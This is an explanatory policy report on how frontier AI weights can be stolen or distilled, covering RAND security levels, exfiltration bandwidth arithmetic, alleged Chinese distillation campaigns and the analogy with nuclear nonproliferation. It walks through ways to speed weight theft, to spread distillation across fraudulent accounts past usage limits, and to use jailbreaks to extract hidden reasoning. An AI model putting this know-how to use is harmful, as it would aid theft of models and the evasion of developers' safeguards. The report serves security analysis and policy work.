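The same state can be an SL4 or an SL5 attacker, depending on how badly it wants the model. SL4 covers the kind of operation a top cyber power can run more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the rare operations on which it spends almost without limit.

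Employees are a large part of the problem because they don't have to break in. SL2 offers no protection against them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Measures that guard against dishonest staff also help against an outsider who has taken over an honest employee's laptop.

RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement. RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's software, while the most capable state has more than an 80% chance. These estimates assume an ordinary technology company with basic defences, and exploiting such a flaw may not be enough to reach the weights. The experts agreed much less about what states can do than about what amateurs can. RAND says its levels are not a complete standard or a set of compliance rules, so two assessors could reasonably rate the same company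 differently.

### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights. RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the best of their time, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the most elaborate state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret and continue using the model.

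Toner (2026), who heads a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described three thefts of other AI secrets in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. A few months later, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies. Toner estimates that the weights of a leading model take up several terabytes, which is about as much data as the hackers took from Mercor.

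### How well OpenAI and Anthropic guard their weights

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters said in a report carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the ratings.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, gave a similar assessment on the record, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Gupta takes the ratings to mean that the companies can deter criminals but perhaps not states. This may be too generous for a company just below level 3. Level 3 security should stop crime syndicates and dishonest employees, so a company without it might lose its weights to either.

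Anthropic had already admitted much of this in an August 2026 risk report. It said its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the required level. This admission is better evidence than the anonymous ratings, since a company gains little by exaggerating its own weaknesses.

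After the story appeared, Anthropic said that countering state attackers would take more investment and cooperation with government. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

In May 2024, RAND urged developers to keep all copies of their weights in a few monitored places, cut the number of people with access, and set up programmes against insider threats. It said none of its priority measures was widely in place but all were feasible within a year. Most of these measures belong to level 3. If the reported ratings are right, two and a half years later two leading companies had either not fully followed that advice or had barely done so.

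Part of the reason is that security slows research. Rosen said stronger protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and limiting what employees can access, which could delay new models. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard that shows what level 5 could involve. It is designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. The developer would keep the weights in sealed enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and the enclaves would run only software the developer had tested and signed. Only people with the highest clearance could enter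 the secure areas unescorted, and they would have to work in pairs.

The draft's goal is for developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Developers would need to start early because suitable buildings and chips take years to design. The draft also expresses doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

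### How long it takes to move a model

A leading model's weights make a very large file, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves its hardware. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second can move that in 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. If the hardware lets out only 1 megabit a second, the transfer takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A developer that notices the leak after a week will have lost less than 8% of the file.

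Such a limit would hardly affect a research team that uses the model for text. At about six bytes a word, 1 megabit a second still carries some 20,000 words a second, though that is far too little for a popular public service. Large training runs would suffer more, because groups of chips in different places have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues propose using encrypted drives for any transfer above the limit, and they concede that training across several sites may then be infeasible.

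The limit slows the theft, but the developer still has to find the thief before the copying is done. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and the theft would take only 93 days. A thief who controls ten separate connections, each with its own limit, can send a tenth of the file through each and finish in about nine days. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve the time but reduce the model's quality somewhat. Someone inside the building could also carry out a terabyte on a pocket-sized drive, so developers need searches and guards as well as network limits.

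Larger models take proportionately longer to transfer. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take about 259 days at 1 megabit a second.

Limits on data don't protect the ideas behind a model. Toner says a valuable training technique may fit in a single sentence, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival would still need chips and data to use these ideas.

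### How distillation works

Distillation is a normal part of AI development. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into smaller, faster ones called Gemini Flash. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the one that learns from them is called the student.

Google researchers developed the technique in 2015 for recognising images and speech. In the original version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher rates a picture as 90% likely to be a cat, 9% a lynx and 1% a dog, the student learns that the animal looks more like a lynx than a dog, which the label "cat" alone would not show. An outsider copying a chatbot normally sees only the finished text, so each answer carries less information and the outsider needs more answers.

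With language models, a copier usually works like this:

1. It starts with a model of its own that has been through the first stage of training and can already write fluently.
2. It picks a skill, such as repairing software, and sends the teacher a large number of tasks that require it.
3. It collects the answers, including the reasoning behind them where it can get it, and throws out the bad ones. With software, it can run the code to see whether it works.
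4. It fine-tunes its own model on the tasks and answers that remain.

During fine-tuning, a program goes through each answer one token at a time. It checks what probability *p* the student gave to the token that the teacher actually wrote, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error:

error = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. After training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only 0.5. Training on millions of answers makes the student respond to such tasks much as the teacher does.

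A copier can also use the teacher model to score answers the student model writes, then train the student to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A model's reasoning is especially valuable to someone copying its abilities because it shows the student model, which is trained on the copied outputs, how to solve a problem. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches the student almost nothing about other problems. Some developers therefore hide their models' full reasoning from users, and copiers have used jailbreaks to get it.

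### What the copy lacks

The student learns only from the teacher's answers it sees. If nobody asks the teacher about tax law, the student does not get better at it. The student may also learn the teacher's mistakes. A much smaller student may be unable to reproduce a difficult skill reliably, however many examples it gets. Toner therefore says that distillation cannot steal an entire model. It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer still needs chips, capable engineers and a decent model to start from.

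The student model lacks the safeguards that run on the teacher's servers, and it learns to refuse requests as the teacher does only if the copier leaves examples of refusals in the training data. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, research suggests that distillation without the developer's consent can produce a model with substantial abilities and weaker limits on their use.

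The teacher's safeguards limit what a copier can collect. A filter that blocks answers about biological weapons also keeps those answers out of the student's training data, unless the copier finds a jailbreak. But developers can't block many of the abilities that help criminals, such as writing software or carrying out a long task without supervision, because they sell those same abilities to ordinary customers.

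### What the American companies disclosed

In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each described attempts by outsiders to distil their models.

OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect outputs from OpenAI's models, and had sent requests through third parties to get around its restrictions. OpenAI called what it had seen "indicative of ongoing attempts" by DeepSeek, according to Defense One (2026). Google reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities and said they had increased over the previous year.

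Anthropic gave the most detailed account, accusing three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, mostly about writing software and using other programs. Moonshot also focused on using other programs, while DeepSeek focused on reasoning and having Claude grade answers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude's abilities with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

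The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might well reach. RAND's level 3 includes a limit on each account's use, but someone who spreads the copying across thousands of accounts can stay below it.

Sixteen million exchanges are too few to train a language model from scratch. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, they total 16 billion tokens, well under 1% of the trillions of words in a leading model's training data. But they are a very large dataset for fine-tuning, which can work with as few as 1,000 examples.

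In June 2026, Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026).

### The White House memo

The US government made the same accusation on 23 April 2026, in a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy. He wrote that foreign actors, mainly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to run "industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. He named no companies.

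Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* reports that Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, though they sell for less. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that he also said they appear to match American models. Both can be true, because a copy trained on the kinds of task that appear in public tests may score close to the original and still do worse on unfamiliar work.

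Kratsios also wrote that distillation lets these actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models. But a copier doesn't have to remove anything, because one that does nothing about safety also ends up without the developer's filters.

### What three US agencies alleged in September

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, that named six Chinese companies. The agencies alleged that these companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the allegations against each company.

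| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | What it allegedly wanted to improve |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | R1 and V3, including reasoning, legal work and use of other programs |
| Moonshot AI | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o and others | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, including software and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Qwen's customer service and handling of multi-step tasks |
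| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | M2 |
| StepFun | Versions of Claude and GPT-5 | Step 4's coding and use of other programs |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies supported these claims by describing how the companies behaved. Groups of accounts had similar registration and payment details, and some sent thousands or millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. StepFun spread its work across pools of employees' accounts. Several companies bought access from "transfer stations", resellers that offer American models cheaply and hide where requests come from.

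This behaviour is specific and hard to explain as ordinary customer use. It is good evidence that the companies collected answers on a large scale, but it doesn't show how much their models improved as a result. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the accused companies, had pressed hard for the investigation.

The agencies linked DeepSeek's distillation campaign to R1 and V3, but the models it allegedly distilled include GPT-5, which came out seven months after R1. Answers from GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. SecureWorld points out that they offered no independent estimate of the true cost.

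The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is weaker than saying Beijing ordered them. SecureWorld notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction.

They advised American developers to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share intelligence with one another, and quietly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation. The developer has to keep the downgrade secret because an account holder who knows about it can switch accounts. But The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm then leaves an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to find out.

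### The replies, and how much distillation explains

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development of AI. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the United States is extending an older narrative about stolen intellectual property to cover distillation, and that more export controls and sanctions will follow.

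Some American companies also object to how broadly critics use the word "theft". In a joint letter on 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others called distillation an essential technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with taking data without permission. The next month, Meta released an open-weight model and said it had used distillation throughout the model's training.

The law is unsettled too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google consider the campaigns a breach of their terms of service, which are contracts. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, and that US companies have therefore lobbied instead of suing. A bill in Congress would authorise sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The American companies are also awkward plaintiffs because artists, authors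 and news organisations are suing them over the material they trained on, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

Copying saves rivals time and money, but experts disagree about how much it has helped Chinese AI. The three agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. She says that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much, and that Chinese researchers are innovative.

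She testified five months before the advisory, so she had less evidence about the scale of the campaigns. But her main point still holds, because the number of exchanges doesn't measure their effect. The cleanest test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without, and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models, and they have no reason to publish the outcome.

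Even a modest contribution matters for misuse if the student's weights become public. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are open-weight models. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, answers from Claude Fable 5 helped train a model that anyone can now download. Chinese security forces may benefit too. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, distilled models are already being used or considered for surveillance and for military and cyber operations. Anthropic can ban the accounts that collected the answers, but it cannot control the models trained on them.

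## How the spread of AI differs from the spread of nuclear weapons

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, or remove from a rival model what it learned from another model's answers. Governments have been better at containing nuclear weapons. Only nine states had them more than seventy years after Hiroshima, according to Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), and no terrorist or criminal group was believed ever to have had one. Many proposals for controlling AI therefore borrow from nuclear arms control. Whether these proposals can work depends on why nuclear weapons spread so slowly.

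### A material that inspectors can count

Secrecy is not the main reason nuclear weapons have spread slowly. Spies helped the Soviet Union test its first atomic bomb four years after the United States used one, and Bostrom writes that without them it would have succeeded within another year or two.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is producing the several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium it needs. These are fissile materials, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, a state has to mine, process and enrich uranium, or irradiate it in a reactor and then reprocess the spent fuel to get plutonium. That takes large, expensive plants and specialised equipment, which satellite imagery and customs checks have a fair chance of detecting.

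Fissile material also can't be copied. A thief who takes a kilogram leaves the owner a kilogram short, so a careful count can reveal the theft.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, accounts for nuclear material in "significant quantities". *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that this is the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%. The figures allow for losses during processing, and Moore warns against reading them as the minimum needed for a bomb.

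If a plant's records show 400 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors can find only 391, the missing 9 kilograms are more than one significant quantity, so the agency has a serious problem to investigate. The agency schedules its inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. Moore notes that if it halved the significant quantity for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

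The system for controlling nuclear weapons has other gaps. The IAEA has no legal authority over how states guard their nuclear material against theft. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty that commits other states to forgo nuclear weapons, and North Korea left it. But even a state outside the treaty needs the material to build a weapon, and this requirement has kept the number of nuclear powers small.

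### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment removes this obstacle. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

Szilard wants to keep the dangerous idea secret, so he has to persuade other physicists not to publish related work. Few will listen unless he explains why, but explaining would spread the idea. Even if the US government bans nuclear physics, the physicists who lose their jobs will wonder what the secret is, and some will guess it. Scientists abroad will discover it independently.

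The government could try to confiscate the ingredients instead, but civilisation can hardly do without metal, and pieces of glass would lie around long after a ban. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. Bostrom describes an optimistic scenario in which society survives through informants, police raids on homes and constant surveillance, and a pessimistic one in which it collapses.

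The only difference between this imaginary world and ours is that the material is easy to get. Its people are no worse than ours, and its governments are no more foolish. Suppose one person in a million would use such a weapon. The expected number of users is 0.1 if 100,000 people have the means, and 8,000 if all eight billion people do.

Bostrom develops this into the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens preventive policing or global government. He defines devastation as an outcome at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

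The danger of a technology depends on how destructive it is as well as how easy it is to use. Copying one of today's AI models is even easier than collecting the glass and batteries for a hypothetical "easy nuke", but a model is not itself a weapon. Someone who wants to use it to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A hacker needs little beyond a computer and an internet connection, but most cyberattacks kill nobody.

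The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubts the common claim that small groups can do more and more damage, and said he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that extreme but very unlikely scenarios make a poor basis for policy. Hanson is right to ask for data, and tests of AI models' abilities don't provide it because they don't measure damage. But past damage is a weak guide to rare catastrophes, since the data won't include one until it happens.

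Bostrom also suggests more limited measures, such as having a few closely monitored providers offer DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy a machine. This is much like keeping a closed AI model on a developer's servers, and it fails in the same way if someone publishes the design of the machine.

### The ingredients of an AI model

An AI developer needs chips, electricity, data, skilled people and algorithms, and uses them to produce the weights. Only some of these resemble uranium.

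Chips are the part of AI most like fissile material. They are physical objects that a few factories make at great expense, and each chip can be in only one data centre at a time. Inspectors also benefit from how quickly chips age. Plutonium remains usable for decades, whereas newer AI chips outperform older ones within a few years, so a country that can no longer get new chips gradually falls behind.

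Electricity is harder to ration because everyone uses it, but very large users stand out. Bengio and colleagues list energy and data among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

Data is easy to copy, although good data on a specialised subject may be expensive to collect. Skilled people can change employers or found a rival company. Algorithms are ideas, and researchers can publish them, take them to new jobs or discover them independently, as Szilard's colleagues would have done.

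A nuclear programme produces nothing like the finished weights of an AI model, which can be copied for the price of a hard drive. Enriching uranium can take a state years, and the result cannot be duplicated that cheaply.

### Training a model and running it

A rough calculation shows how much less hardware a finished model needs. Assume that training takes 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this estimate for xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, though it marks the figure as speculative. Assume also that the developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then:

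training time = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 average American homes use. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $1 billion. The power company, the chip supplier, the builders and anyone with good satellite pictures would know about such a site.

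If the finished weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, thirteen chips can hold the weights. Sixteen chips provide 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves 280 for the model's working memory. They fit in two ordinary AI servers and draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly what a public charging point delivers to an electric car. Renting all sixteen would cost $48 an hour.

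Training the model takes 100,000 chips, while running it takes 16. Controls on chips can therefore work well before and during training, but they become much weaker once other people have the weights. An inspector could easily find the training site but would have little hope of finding two servers in an office basement.

An offender doesn't need to own servers, because many companies rent out access to open-weight models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models through simulated attacks on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an attempt of that length cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker could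 afford many more attempts with it.

### When running a model takes many chips

The 16 chips run one copy of the model, which is enough for a person or a small group. Running thousands of AI agents at once takes far more chips.

Memory is one limit on how many agents a set of chips can run. If each agent needed 7 gigabytes to keep track of a long task (an invented figure), the 280 spare gigabytes on each set of 16 chips would hold 40 agents, and 10,000 agents would need 250 sets, or 4,000 chips. An operator with a good engineer could use fewer chips by spreading each copy of the weights over 64 chips, which have 5,120 gigabytes in total. Each copy would then leave room for 588 agents, so about 1,100 chips would do if they could also calculate fast enough.

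| Task | Chips | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model for 145 days | 100,000 | 140 megawatts | About $1 billion in total |
| Running one copy | 16 | 22 kilowatts | $48 an hour |
| Running 10,000 agents at once | 1,100 to 4,000 | 1.5 to 5.6 megawatts | $3,300 to $12,000 an hour |

Few criminal groups could run 10,000 agents for long, since a year would cost between $29 million and $105 million. But a criminal group could rent that many for an afternoon, and a state could run them all year.

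Models also need more compute for each answer than they used to. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers let a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, a method that has led to particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science. A thief with 16 chips could use the same method, but would have to wait longer or run fewer agents.

Chips for running models are in short supply as well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. An offender who wants to use AI on a large scale has to compete with companies for these chips.

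The material bottleneck is therefore weakest for harms that need only a few successful attempts, such as getting advice on a biological weapon, and stronger for harms that depend on volume, such as watching a whole population or attacking thousands of companies at once.

### Who makes the chips

Governments can hope to control AI chips because so few companies can make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) traces the supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for advanced AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones and depends on machines that print extremely fine patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

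A government that can influence one of these companies can cut off customers all over the world. The United States has used this power since 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips, although smugglers get some through. Uranium is less concentrated, since many countries have deposits. Enrichment is concentrated in fewer places, but a determined state can build its own plant. No state, including the United States, has yet built the whole chip supply chain on its own.

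The restrictions appear to be affecting China's AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu postponed releases of its GLM models after the US government tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese customers. Because Zhipu publishes its weights, rules aimed at a rival state can also slow the spread of AI to criminals elsewhere, who would have to wait longer for its next model.

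But restrictions give affected companies a reason to find other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on chips from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer. If Chinese chips become good enough, American export rules will lose much of their effect.

### Why the bottleneck in training is widening

Unlike the amount of fissile material in a bomb, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks considerably from year to year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods.

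Suppose the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, and that training one takes 100,000 chips and 145 days at the start. After two years, about 11,000 chips could train an equally good model in the same time. After four years, about 1,200 could, even if the chips had not improved. The number needed would drop below 10,000 during the third year, so a control that covers only sites with more than 10,000 chips would then miss a smaller site training such a model.

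A more extreme example is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, while Grok 4, released less than seven months earlier, scored 147. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, about 1/86 as many as Grok 4. Under the same assumptions as before, 1,000 chips could do this training in 168 days, and renting them would cost about $12 million.

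This comparison exaggerates the trend. The figure for Grok 4 is uncertain, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, only 11 times as many as Kimi K2.5 used, though that estimate is speculative too. The totals also leave out the compute used in failed experiments. If Moonshot learned from the answers of American models, as US agencies allege, some of the computing was done on other companies' chips.

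More efficient methods also help the leading developers. A company with 100,000 chips can use these methods to train a much better model than before, so those with the most compute may stay ahead. Chip controls can help preserve that lead, but they cannot long prevent others from obtaining AI with a particular ability, such as finding flaws in a web browser.

### How long open-weight models take to catch up

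The time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first equally capable open-weight model roughly measures how fast AI abilities spread. This delay matters more to an individual or a criminal group than the cost of training, because they can download the open-weight model instead of training their own.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index, which combines many different tests, and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, September) reported that Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the gap at 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks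 that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

In July 2026, AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst might manage to others that need a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on attacking a simulated corporate network that nobody was defending. The full attack required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, though AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

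In similar tests of models from most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up. Later evidence is less clear. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) used Epoch's own index of hacking ability to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI had tested. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the gap may not have widened. In Anthropic's test on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 came close to a closed model released only four months earlier.

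The newest general figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones is from 3 December. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Without Chinese developers, open-weight models would therefore trail by about three months more.

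| Source | What it compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI (2026) | General ability of GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | December 2026 | 3 months |

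Some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model had appeared. If developers published a new leading open-weight model every 90 days, and each was 60 days behind on its release, the lag would range from 60 to 150 days and average 105.

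The true gap is probably larger than most of these figures. Edwards and Emberson note that companies sometimes hold back their best closed models, so the comparison leaves those models out. Developers may also tune their models to well-known public tests. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

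Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months for Chinese models as chip rules and defences against distillation take effect, although this is closer to a guess than a measurement. Even nine months is short compared with the four years the Soviet Union needed to match the first American bomb, and most countries have never built one. When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, people around the world can download them the same day.

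Not everyone who can download a leading model can run it. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, so holding it in memory takes at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

### Inspection, ownership and deterrence

The material is the most important difference between the two technologies, but several others follow from it or add to it.

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
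| Detection | Enrichment plants and reactors are large and hard to hide | A large training site is visible, but a finished model can run on two servers |
| Verification | Inspectors weigh material and compare it with the records | Inspectors could count chips, but would also have to know what the chips were computing, and could not prove that nobody had kept a copy of a model |
| Civilian use | Power stations mostly use uranium enriched far below weapons grade | The same model can write business software and malware |
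| Private ownership | Companies run civilian plants under licence, but only states own weapons | Companies develop the most capable models, own them and sell access |
| Deterrence | A state that attacks can expect retaliation | Attackers are often hard to identify, and a gang or lone offender has no territory to threaten |

The civilian uses of AI make it much harder to inspect than nuclear technology. A nuclear inspector can allow a power station to operate while watching for signs of enrichment beyond what it needs. An AI inspector who finds 4,000 chips in use doesn't know whether they are running a bank's customer service or a cyberattack. To find out, the inspector would have to see what the chips are processing, which companies and their customers have good reasons to keep private.

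Governments started the nuclear weapons programmes and owned the weapons, so they could negotiate over them. Leading AI models belong to private companies, which would have to be persuaded to limit access even though they earn money by giving it to as many customers as possible. A government that wants to limit access therefore has to act against one of its own most valuable industries. It also has to deal with millions of people who use AI every day at work, a problem nuclear policymakers never faced.

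Deterrence still has some value against states. A government that used AI to cause mass deaths could expect the same response as if it had used any other weapon, provided others could trace the attack to it. But the threat would do little to deter an anonymous fraudster or a group that expects to die in its own attack.

### The debate over the analogy

The best-known case for treating AI somewhat like nuclear weapons is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It proposes that states track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also calls for developers to protect their models' weights from theft and build safeguards into the models.

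The same paper proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seems close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to build such a system. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already roughly in this situation.

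In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack. To deter a rival from developing superintelligence, states would have to act before any attack, based on what they believed about the rival's research. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, objects that they could easily misjudge that research. They might miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed few chips, or attack a project that was no threat. This kind of deterrence is also meant for a race between states and would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded model.

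Sastry and colleagues make a more limited argument for controlling compute. Large numbers of chips are detectable because they need big buildings and a lot of power. Chips can also be counted, suppliers can refuse to provide them, and their supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms have hardly any of these properties, so compute is the easiest input for a government to monitor, direct towards useful projects or withhold.

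Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, but they also describe the limits of controlling AI through chips. Such controls weaken as training becomes more efficient, and some dangerous models, such as specialised ones for biology, may never need much compute. Careless controls could also invade people's privacy or concentrate power, so they want controls to focus on very large amounts of compute and leave ordinary users alone. Their argument applies to training leading models and using AI on a large scale, and was never meant to show that a government could stop someone from running a published model on two servers.

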